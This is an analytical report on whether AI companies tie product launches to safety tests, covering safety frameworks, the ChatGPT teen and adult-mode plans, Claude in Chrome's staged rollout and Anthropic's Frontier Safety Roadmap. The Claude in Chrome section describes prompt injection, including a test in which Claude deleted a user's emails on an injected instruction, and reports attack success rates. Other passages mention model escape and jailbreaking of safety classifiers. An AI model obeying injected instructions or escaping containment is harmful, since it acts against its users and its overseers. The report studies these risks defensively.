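# Safety milestones and release criteria in AI companies' product plans

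## Product roadmaps, safety frameworks and the promises they contain

Companies that build advanced AI publish two kinds of plan. Product plans list the models and features a company expects to ship, often with a rough date. Safety plans describe how the company will test its models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if a test gives a worrying result. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Microsoft (Copilot) have all published safety plans since 2023, and all have continued to ship products.

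A company can set a launch date in its product plan without tying it to a test in its safety plan. If it hasn't committed in writing to hold the launch until the test is done, it can release the product on schedule with its safety work unfinished and break no identifiable promise. To tell whether a company has made that commitment, readers need to know how AI products reach the public and what each published document is for.

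### From training to general release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped to guide, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge set of examples, many of them from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from those examples. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Engineers then combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. GPT-5 is a model, for example, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such components. The fifth stage is deployment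 and the sixth is monitoring and updates, though in practice the stages overlap.

Companies usually deploy a model in steps. Their own staff tend to get it first, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy page from November 2026, has separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A limited preview may follow, in which selected customers or testers try the product, and then general release to everyone who is eligible. Giving a model or feature to a small group first and to wider groups later is called staged release. It means faults can show up while few people can exploit them. Ordinary software is also released in stages. Microsoft, for example, labels a feature "rolling out" when only the first customers have it and "launched" when all the applicable customers do.

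A promise to test a model "before release" is ambiguous. It could mean before staff use the model, before the preview, before general release or before each later update, and these can be months apart. Updates matter because giving an existing model a web browser or access to a user's files can let it do damage that it could not do at launch.

Some risks also begin before a model's public launch, so a check at launch comes too late to prevent them. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety framework (2023) separated "deployment risks", which come from people using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. Containment risks include theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's escape during internal use.

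### The documents and their readers

A product roadmap is a company's published list or timetable of features and models it plans to ship. Its main readers are customers, who may have to retrain staff or change their own software when a feature arrives. *Using the Microsoft 365 Roadmap*, by the Microsoft blogger pri2agarwalz (2024), describes that list as a way to help subscribers plan and communicate changes. The dates are tentative. Microsoft calls the ones on its Copilot roadmap "estimated release dates" and adds that "All information is subject to change." Release notes are short entries in which the people who maintain a product describe what has changed in the version users now have.

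A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a test gives a worrying result. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, that trigger stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues call this structure an "if-then commitment". For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the developer adds tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

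Senior people write these policies, at least at the two companies that published first. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive recalled spending 10 to 20 per cent of his working time for three months on the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), while a co-founder spent half of theirs. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, whose upper capability thresholds are High and Critical. Under the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a dedicated team ran the tests and reported to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which advised the leadership and the board. Readers of these policies include employees, governments and outside researchers, but few customers have much reason to read them.

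A framework covers many models over several years, while a system card (some companies say model card) describes the tests, risks and safeguards for one model. Companies usually publish the card at launch, and it is the obvious place for an outsider to check whether the tests that a framework calls for took place. In February 2026 Anthropic added two more documents. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of dated safety goals. Its Risk Report is a periodic public assessment of the risks from all the models it has released. The report also covers models used only inside the company if Anthropic judges that they could pose significant risks beyond those of the released ones.

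### Three kinds of promise

The promises in these documents come in three kinds, here with an invented example of each:

- A dated goal is a safety task with a published target date, whose completion can be checked: "By 1 July we will have hired an outside firm to try to steal our model weights."
- A release condition is something that must be true before a model or feature moves to the next group of users: "We will not ship the shopping agent until it ignores hidden instructions on 99 of our 100 test web pages."
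- A disclosure promise commits the company to telling the public something: "We will publish the results of those tests on launch day."

Only the release condition ties safety work to the product schedule. A company with a dated safety goal could ship a dangerous product on 20 June, meet the goal on 1 July, and still have kept its promise. The release condition sets no date, and the company can satisfy it by delaying the release. A disclosure promise doesn't require the company to delay anything, but without one the public may never learn whether the shopping agent passed.

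OpenAI set a release condition in 2023, saying it would deploy a model only if the model's risk score, with safeguards in place, was "medium" or lower. It would continue developing a model only if the score was "high" or lower. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company also made a disclosure promise, to keep publishing test findings with each release of a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time). A promise Anthropic made in 2023 is harder to classify. The company said it would define the tests for its fourth safety level before first training a model that belonged at the third. This is a deadline, but it depends on the pace of AI progress rather than a calendar date.

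A roadmap can also set precise goals without firmly committing the company to them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund (2026) note that the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are detailed and public, and that the company states plainly that they are not hard commitments.

### What to ask of a promise

Anthropic's 2023 RSP defines its third safety level with one specific criterion and one vague one. Anthropic would class a model at that level if the model succeeded at least half the time, in aggregate, on a listed set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. It would also do so if access to the model "would substantially increase the risk" of a deliberate catastrophe. Anyone with the task list and the model can compute the first result, but the second criterion requires judgement,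 and two honest experts could disagree about whether a model meets it.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company published a system card on launch day. The self-copying test is specific but hard to check, because outsiders rarely have access to an unreleased model. One remedy is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Without this or a similar arrangement, the company sets its own test, runs it and reports the score. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's new reporting system as largely the company "grading its own homework", though they think the reports are worth having.

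Amodei said in 2023 that companies should turn the protocols in a safety framework into product and research requirements, with the expectation that a missed safety deadline would directly affect their ability to keep training models and to ship on time. He added that Anthropic's RSP was a formal directive of the board and that a designated officer was responsible for compliance. The Frontier Safety Roadmap has a much lighter sanction. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic wrote that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. Damage to its reputation matters to a company that sells itself on safety, but the company can still weigh that damage against the revenue from a launch, and a release condition should prevent that trade-off.

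### Where safety frameworks came from

The idea came from ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and now calls itself METR. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the group argued that people who disagree about AI risk could still agree on a conditional plan. The developer would commit to stop if dangerous abilities appear and to carry on if they don't, which addresses both those who expect catastrophe and those who think the worry is premature. The plan depends on tests that give warning in time, and ARC Evals admitted that nobody could be sure of building them. It said a good policy names the abilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed, the testing procedure, the response (including a pause) and the means of holding the developer to its commitments. The group expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did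 not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with substantial advice. Its format came from the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter laboratories for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second of its AI Safety Levels and committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Governments also pressed developers for such policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records a request that developers publish theirs before the summit at Bletchley Park that November. OpenAI followed on 18 December with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass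 destruction, persuasion and autonomy.

Two companies' policies became an international pledge on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

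That last item is a specific disclosure promise with a date, and it is easy to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from early 2025, lists twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All but Magic and NVIDIA were among the sixteen original signatories. Six companies that had made the pledge, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The pledge was voluntary, and its text contains no penalty for missing the date. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still counted the same twelve frameworks, nine of which included conditions for halting a deployment.

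### Why publish a plan, and why not

Companies publish safety frameworks partly for their own benefit. METR argued that to write one, a company has to decide which abilities its present protections could not handle, and so which protections to build next. Amodei reported that Anthropic's security and testing teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the third safety level in time. Customers want roadmaps so that they can make their own plans. Regulators want to see how a company will meet its legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. A company that accepts a burdensome safeguard would also like its competitors to accept it, and Amodei hoped that public frameworks would start a "race to the top".

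However, publishing a launch date helps competitors, and publishing a detailed account of a safeguard may help people who want to get around it. The two governments' text of the Seoul commitments lets signatories withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Because a company must comply with what it writes, its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording loose to limit liability.

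The strongest objection to strict commitments is that they leave developers too little flexibility. In 2023 Anthropic compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it", since it was writing rules for models that did not yet exist. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. METR had foreseen this and proposed letting a company continue if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable danger and it had exhausted its other options, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic used a version of the competition argument when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, it also argued that strict conditions had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very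 expensive safeguards or a halt.

On balance, Williams and Freund prefer that companies admit such constraints rather than keep commitments they won't follow in practice. They still see a drawback, because breaking a pledge to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They do not expect the same reaction to a published report in which a company calls the risk unacceptably high and justifies going ahead anyway.

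## Safety steps in feature roadmaps: Microsoft 365, ChatGPT and Claude in Chrome

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish lists of AI features, with dates and the customers who can use them. The entries have no field for a risk assessment or a release condition. A few descriptions mention a test or a safeguard, but without a result or a pass mark. When OpenAI and Anthropic attached safety steps to a feature, they explained them in separate blog posts. Two of those cases are documented well enough to follow from the first announcement to the latest status: OpenAI's plans for teenagers and adults on ChatGPT, and Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude in Chrome.

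### What an entry records

The Microsoft 365 roadmap covers Microsoft's office software for businesses. By November 2026 Microsoft had renamed it the Microsoft Copilot Roadmap, after its AI assistant. *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates*, a web page that reposts the entries, includes one from late 2025 for a feature that turned a Copilot page into PowerPoint slides. The entry had a title, a short description, an ID number (499425), the products concerned, an audience ("Worldwide (Standard Multi-Tenant)", meaning ordinary commercial customers) and a release month, November 2025. Entries also have a status, such as "In Development" or "Launched". In March 2026 Microsoft still offered some features through an early channel, Targeted release, before they reached everyone else.

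The description is free text, so Microsoft could put safety information there. In November 2026 its "coming soon" list included Autopilot, an assistant that takes a goal from the user and keeps working on it. Microsoft says Autopilot works "within the guardrails set by you and your organization". Another entry describes a feature that gives AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) their own accounts and mailboxes. Microsoft says administrators can control the agents' access. It doesn't mention a test in either entry.

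Autopilot was at that point in a staged release, available only to eligible customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early access programme for experimental AI features. Microsoft invites Frontier customers to send feedback and influence what ships to everybody, but the roadmap gives no criterion for moving a feature out of the programme.

The Microsoft 365 roadmap is least informative when Microsoft stops a feature. In October 2025, cloudscout.one (2025), a site that tracks changes to the entries, recorded that Microsoft had stopped rolling out a feature that let Copilot analyse whatever people shared on screen during a Teams meeting. Microsoft wrote that after further review it was "not able to continue rolling this out at this time". The review might have found a security problem, poor quality or high costs. A week later, the site recorded the removal of the Skills agent, which used AI to infer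 what every employee was good at. Microsoft said it was not releasing the agent to "GA", or general availability, but gave no reason.

Readers know about these two cases because others kept copies of the entries. Microsoft removes an entry from the site once it releases the feature to general availability, cancels it or postpones it, so anyone comparing the promised month with the actual one has to rely on outside trackers. The listed status can also be wrong. In December 2025, *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates* carried an apology from Microsoft for marking a SharePoint feature as launched when it was still in development.

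A customer who reads the Autopilot entry cannot tell which safety tests Microsoft ran, or whether a bad result would have delayed the rollout. This does not show that Microsoft skips safety tests, and the company has a separate safety framework.

### Release notes as evidence

Release notes cover changes already made, so they can't set out a plan, but they could record that a feature had met a condition. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* date and describe each feature, and usually list the subscription plans, devices and countries that have it and its stage, such as beta or gradual rollout. The entry for 29 September 2026 introduces dots, which are agents that stay on between conversations and have their own cloud computer. OpenAI limited them to users aged 18 and over on two expensive plans, excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and switched dots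 off by default for large companies. The entry doesn't give reasons for these restrictions or conditions for lifting them.

A month later OpenAI let some American users exchange text messages with their dots through an outside company, Linq. This entry does mention a safety check, which OpenAI describes as "extensive penetration testing with our frontier models and third-party security firms", meaning that AI models and hired specialists tried to break in. It doesn't say what they found, or whether anything had to be fixed before release. For ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things, OpenAI described the safeguards in some detail in November 2026. The user reviews the seller, items and total, then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan, and the agent never sees the real card number. This description helps customers decide whether to use Wallet, but it doesn't include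 how often the safeguards fail.

Anthropic's *Release notes* are similar but often shorter. The entry for Claude Duet, a new app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent", is dated 21 October 2026 and has two sentences, which give the stage (research preview), the eligible plans and a link to a blog post. According to a 9 November entry in the *Claude Platform release notes*, the version for developers, only organisations that have passed a verification programme can use the model Claude Mythos 5.2, so the condition applies to the customer, as with the dots.

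The notes are good evidence of when something happened but not of why. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and called it a model "we've made safe for general use". Three days later it suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, and on 1 July it began restoring access to both. The entries for the suspension and the restoration give no reason and refer readers to a separate statement.

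### Teenagers and adults on ChatGPT

*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, was OpenAI's first dated plan for younger users. It previewed 120 days of work, running to 31 December, in four areas: help for more people in crisis, easier access to emergency services and experts, links to trusted contacts, and protection for teenagers. OpenAI said it would try to launch "as many of these improvements as possible this year". This goal would be hard to miss because the plan doesn't say how many improvements would be enough.

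One item in OpenAI's plan had a deadline that outsiders could check. Within a month, parents would be able to link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, rely on rules for how ChatGPT answers teenagers, turn off features such as memory and chat history, and be warned if the system detected acute distress. Two weeks later, *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) moved the deadline up to the end of September and added hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT.

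OpenAI met both deadlines. *Introducing parental controls* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the launch for all ChatGPT users on 29 September. The controls closely matched the plan and added switches for voice and image generation, but the announcement lists no switch for chat history. When the system detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case before OpenAI contacts the parents. The controls only work if a family sets them up, which requires the teenager to accept a parent's invitation or send one. The teenager can later break the link, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

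Age prediction was meant to cover everyone else. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, applies the teenage settings without asking. OpenAI set no deadline for the system when it announced it on 16 September, and at the end of that month said only that it was building it "over the coming months". OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout on 20 January 2026, about four months after the first announcement. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that the European Union would follow within weeks.

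OpenAI had also promised to treat users as under 18 whenever it was unsure of their age. This inconveniences misclassified adults, who can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). Reuters also noted that OpenAI introduced the system while preparing to allow adult content.

OpenAI set a launch date for ChatGPT's adult mode, then postponed it twice. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. That December, another executive moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode' even further* (2026). In early March, OpenAI postponed it again and gave no new date. The company wanted to work first on higher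 priorities, such as the models' intelligence and personalisation, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the reversal to the three groups in its title. Android Authority reported that OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, gave no launch date, and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content still applied.

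Altman's phrase "verified adults" implies that the adult mode can't be released without a working age check. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcements from these months how accurate the check has to be. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases. According to the same article, ChatGPT has 100 million under-age users a week, so if that rate held for all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million as adults. The promise to default to the teenage settings doesn't help these users, because it applies only when the system is unsure. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had already opposed the plan unanimously, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

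OpenAI held back the adult mode while its age check was letting many minors through, which is roughly what a release condition should achieve, but it isn't clear that the error rate had much to do with the decision. The company's first explanation in March was about priorities and its second was about research, while press reports stress objections from staff and investors. If OpenAI had said in October that it would launch only once the system misclassified fewer than, say, 1 per cent of minors, outsiders would know what had stopped the launch and what would have to change for it to go ahead. As things stand, OpenAI could revive the adult mode with the same error rate without breaking any published promise.

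On 18 August 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, in which it tries to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the chatbot avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Seven weeks after the rollout began, the advocacy group Common Sense Media published its own tests of the product, reporting failures in five key areas and calling it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A year earlier, OpenAI's launch announcement for its parental controls had quoted a director of the same group, who called them "a good starting point".

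### Claude in Chrome: from 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic came closer to publishing a release condition for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and Claude obeys them as if the user had written them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude read an email saying that the user's messages needed to be deleted for security reasons, and deleted them without asking the user.

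Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which Anthropic says launched on 26 August 2025. Before the trial, the company had run 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 23.6 per cent to 11.2 per cent. They included better standing instructions for Claude and a block on high-risk websites such as financial services. For a separate set of four browser-specific attacks, such as form fields invisible to humans, the success rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

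Anthropic said that before making the extension more widely available, it wanted to consider a broader range of attacks and learn how to get the percentages "much closer to zero". This is worded as a release condition, but it has no numerical threshold and leaves unclear whether "more widely available" meant any expansion of the trial or only general release. In the same post, Anthropic said it would expand access gradually as its safeguards improved.

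The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining how anyone could sensibly release such a product without completely reliable protection. But Anthropic had run every test in an "autonomous mode" that it did not recommend. By default, Claude asked before purchases and other high-risk actions, so users who kept that setting could have caught some of the attacks. Their chance of doing so depends on how carefully they read the requests they approve, which the tests didn't measure.

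Anthropic then widened access five times in about a year. The table lists each step with the attack success rates that Anthropic published alongside it.

| Date | Who had access | Published attack success rate, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max users | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max users | None in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | None in the release notes |
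| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers, in beta | 1.4% with the newest model, on a different test |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | None in the release notes |
| Summer 2026 | All paid plans, general release | 0% to 0.3% with the newest models, on a third test |

The September steps are the hardest to reconcile with the condition. Three weeks into the trial, Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold and let Claude continue long tasks while the user looked at another tab. Two weeks later, it admitted the rest of the waiting list and switched the extension to a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, promising "fewer errors". The new model seems to have done little to reduce successful attacks. According to figures Anthropic released in November, attacks with the original safeguards in place succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4.5 and 10.7 per cent against its predecessor.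 Anthropic may have improved the safeguards by the end of September, but it published no rate that would show this.

The November step has much better support. Anthropic had built an automated attacker that combined known techniques and got 100 attempts at each test environment. Improved safeguards cut its success rate against Sonnet 4.5 from 10.8 to 1.9 per cent. Its success rate was lowest against the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 1.4 per cent. Anthropic wrote that these improvements had informed its decision to move the extension from research preview to beta, but warned that even a 1 per cent rate was a meaningful risk. Anthropic thus publicly linked a test result to a wider release, though it published the result and the decision together. Outsiders could not have known beforehand whether a rate of 1.4 per cent, or even 3 per cent, would be low enough for release.

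By the summer of 2026 the old test was no longer useful. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of its attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 (launched on 24 July) or two other recent models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic replaced it with a harder test that uses attacks from professional testers. On this test, 3.8 per cent of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded without extra safeguards. Anthropic then added detectors that scan web content and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request before Claude carries it out. With both in place, the rate was zero for three models and 0.3 per cent for a fourth, Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were of low severity.

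The same announcement shows why a single number can mislead. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported that 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its strongest safeguards at the time. When it ran the harder test on the same model and safeguards, 16.7 per cent succeeded. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning settings and how it graded the outcomes. Still, stronger attacks probably explain most of the gap, and real attackers can use them too. A company that had promised to release its assistant "once the attack rate is below 2 per cent" would have met its condition in November with a system that did badly against skilled attackers.

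This is an objection to using a percentage alone more than to numerical conditions in general. A useful condition would also specify the test and the strength of the attacks, and require the company to replace the test when models start to pass it easily. Anthropic did replace its test, and it published the unflattering result for its older system, which it could have omitted. But neither the pilot announcement nor the later ones set a numerical release condition. They report results, and readers learn which result was good enough only at release.

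Meanwhile, Claude in Chrome began to need less approval from users. In November 2025 Anthropic let users approve a plan once and have Claude carry out all of it without further permission. At general release, Anthropic added automatic approval of actions that the classifier rates as safe. The pilot had blocked financial websites, but Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now says that Claude asks for permission before opening them. The page still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts. A lower attack success rate may well justify these changes, but more people are using the assistant, for more tasks and with fewer confirmations, so the number of successful attacks could rise even as the success rate falls.

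The company's pages are also inconsistent about the product's release stage. The help page describes the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser", although the company has announced general availability. The release notes record every earlier expansion of access but not the general release. The help page also reports an attack success rate below 0.08 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8, from internal testing that combines known techniques. The release notes give dates for five steps in the rollout but none of the attack rates.

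### Safety evaluations of the product itself

The Chrome figures also show why testing the underlying model isn't enough. In November 2025, attacks succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 per cent of the time against the same model inside the improved extension. Someone who knew only the first figure would overestimate the product's risk. Model tests can also lead people to underestimate the risk when a product has tools that the model's testers never tried. Most system cards describe models, so a product built on a model may have no published safety evaluation of its own.

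Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, counted how often this happens. They selected 30 widely used agents publicly available by 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five mainly operated a browser or a device, and thirteen automated work inside companies. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For ChatGPT Agent's card, for example, OpenAI tested whether the agent followed its usage policies and resisted attempts to get round its rules, how often it made things up, and whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents.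 Nine agents had published scores for how well they performed tasks, often without safety results.

The AI Agent Index website identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers disclosed safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for only the same four. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that does much the same job as Claude in Chrome, is one of the other nine. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet gives users little chance to step in during a task, and they found no safety evaluation specific to it and no third-party testing. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no results for Comet. Security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in the product during 2025.

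Products for businesses had the largest gaps. About two thirds of the safety information that the researchers looked for was missing, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants. Their developers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and certificates. HubSpot, for example, reported that a security firm had done penetration testing on its agents but published neither the method nor the results, much like OpenAI's note about text messages. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because the company that sells an agent builder can't foresee every use and the customer who sets up the agent can't inspect the model inside it. Microsoft's agent builder, Copilot Studio, is in this group. It isn't one of the four products with a card of its own, although Staufer and colleagues rank Microsoft among the companies that report most thoroughly on safety.

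These counts cover only published results, and a developer may have thorough results that it keeps private. The researchers ran no tests themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The Index can also miss results that a company publishes in another form. For example, it has no separate entry for Claude in Chrome, although Anthropic had been reporting attack rates for it since August 2025. The 2025 edition is the latest, and it predates Autopilot, dots and Claude Duet.

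## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap: dated goals and their outcomes

Anthropic publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap separately from its product announcements. By 24 November 2026, nine months after introducing the roadmap with version 3 of the RSP, the company had set twelve goals and closed seven, publishing a verdict on each of those it closed. None of the twelve is tied to a product launch, although one goal, since retired, included an audit that Anthropic promised to run before major releases.

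### How the roadmap works

The goals cover security (preventing theft or sabotage of the models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment (making sure the models don't cause harm of their own accord) and policy. Each has a target date. For several of the early goals, *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old versions, also states how confident the company was of meeting them. Anthropic was "highly confident" of finishing a report on data retention but had only "moderate confidence" in a plan to automate attacks on its own safeguards, and described that work as a research problem.

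Anthropic sets and changes the goals itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members. The policy sets no such procedure for moving or dropping a roadmap goal. The board, the trust and all full-time employees receive the complete roadmap, while the public version is redacted. Anthropic says the redactions protect its intellectual property and keep details of its defences from attackers. Employees could therefore notice if Anthropic publicly judged its results too generously, but outsiders would learn of it only if an employee spoke up.

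Anthropic hopes the roadmap will act as a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline will get departments with different managers to work on the same problem. It admits in the RSP that this work can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. As a precedent it cites ASL-3, the protections for the third of its AI Safety Levels, which it activated in May 2025. But when Anthropic explained version 3, it said the old RSP was supposed to require such safeguards before new models could be trained or launched. Late work on ASL-3 could therefore hold up a product, but a missed roadmap goal doesn't have to, so the roadmap's deadlines have less force than the one Anthropic wants to imitate.

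Anthropic, like Williams and Freund, also hopes that other developers will publish their own goals. Its log of changes to the roadmap had twelve entries by 24 November 2026. The last five date from 19 October, and one earlier entry only corrects a mistyped deadline. Each Risk Report must also discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet.

### The twelve goals

The table gives the position on 24 November 2026.

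| Goal | Set in | First target date | Later target date | Outcome | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | None | Met, logged on 2 April | Anthropic |
| Write an internal report on data retention | February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March; no follow-on goal | Anthropic |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July | Anthropic |
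| Uphold Claude's Constitution | February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired on 19 October, partly met | Anthropic |
| Automate red-teaming | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Automate investigations of attacks | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due |
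| Improve security across the company | February 2026 | 1 July 2027 | None | Open; widened on 19 October | Not yet due |
| Study a mock secure research environment, phase 1 | April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without physical security | Anthropic |
| Build a prototype that verifies model outputs | April 2026 | 30 September 2026 | None | Met | Anthropic |
| Propose a policy on embedded evaluators | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | None | Open | Not yet due |
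| Propose a policy on the pace of AI development | October 2026 | 15 January 2027 | None | Open | Not yet due |

Anthropic counts six of the seven closed goals as achieved. Four of these were fairly clearly achieved: the project launch, the data retention report, red-teaming and the output prototype. The company declared the policy goal met a week after its deadline, and it moved the deadline for the mock research environment by four and a half months. It replaced two finished goals with new ones. It set goals for the two chosen projects immediately after the project launch, but it announced the two successors to the first policy goal more than three months after that goal ended.

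### A goal met early and a goal retired

A company is easier to hold to a promise if the criterion is specific, outsiders can check the result, and failure has consequences. The red-teaming goal is specific but does poorly on the other two.

In February, Anthropic promised an in-house method of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The company already ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. These safeguards were classifiers, filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The new method was supposed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined, judged by whether Anthropic's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

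By October Anthropic had built an automated attacker and compared it with human submissions to bounties on biological weapons that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered all 24 combinations of eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

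This is a strong result, since the best human submission is hard to beat. It doesn't fully answer the original question, because the participants' collective ability could also include how many different jailbreaks they find, and Anthropic gave no count. Outsiders also can't repeat the comparison from the published summary, which leaves out the questions, the submissions and the scoring rule. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account. If the system had lost, the company would have had to explain the failure in a Risk Report, but the loss wouldn't have affected any product. Finding vulnerabilities improves safety only once someone fixes them, and the goal set no target for fixing them.

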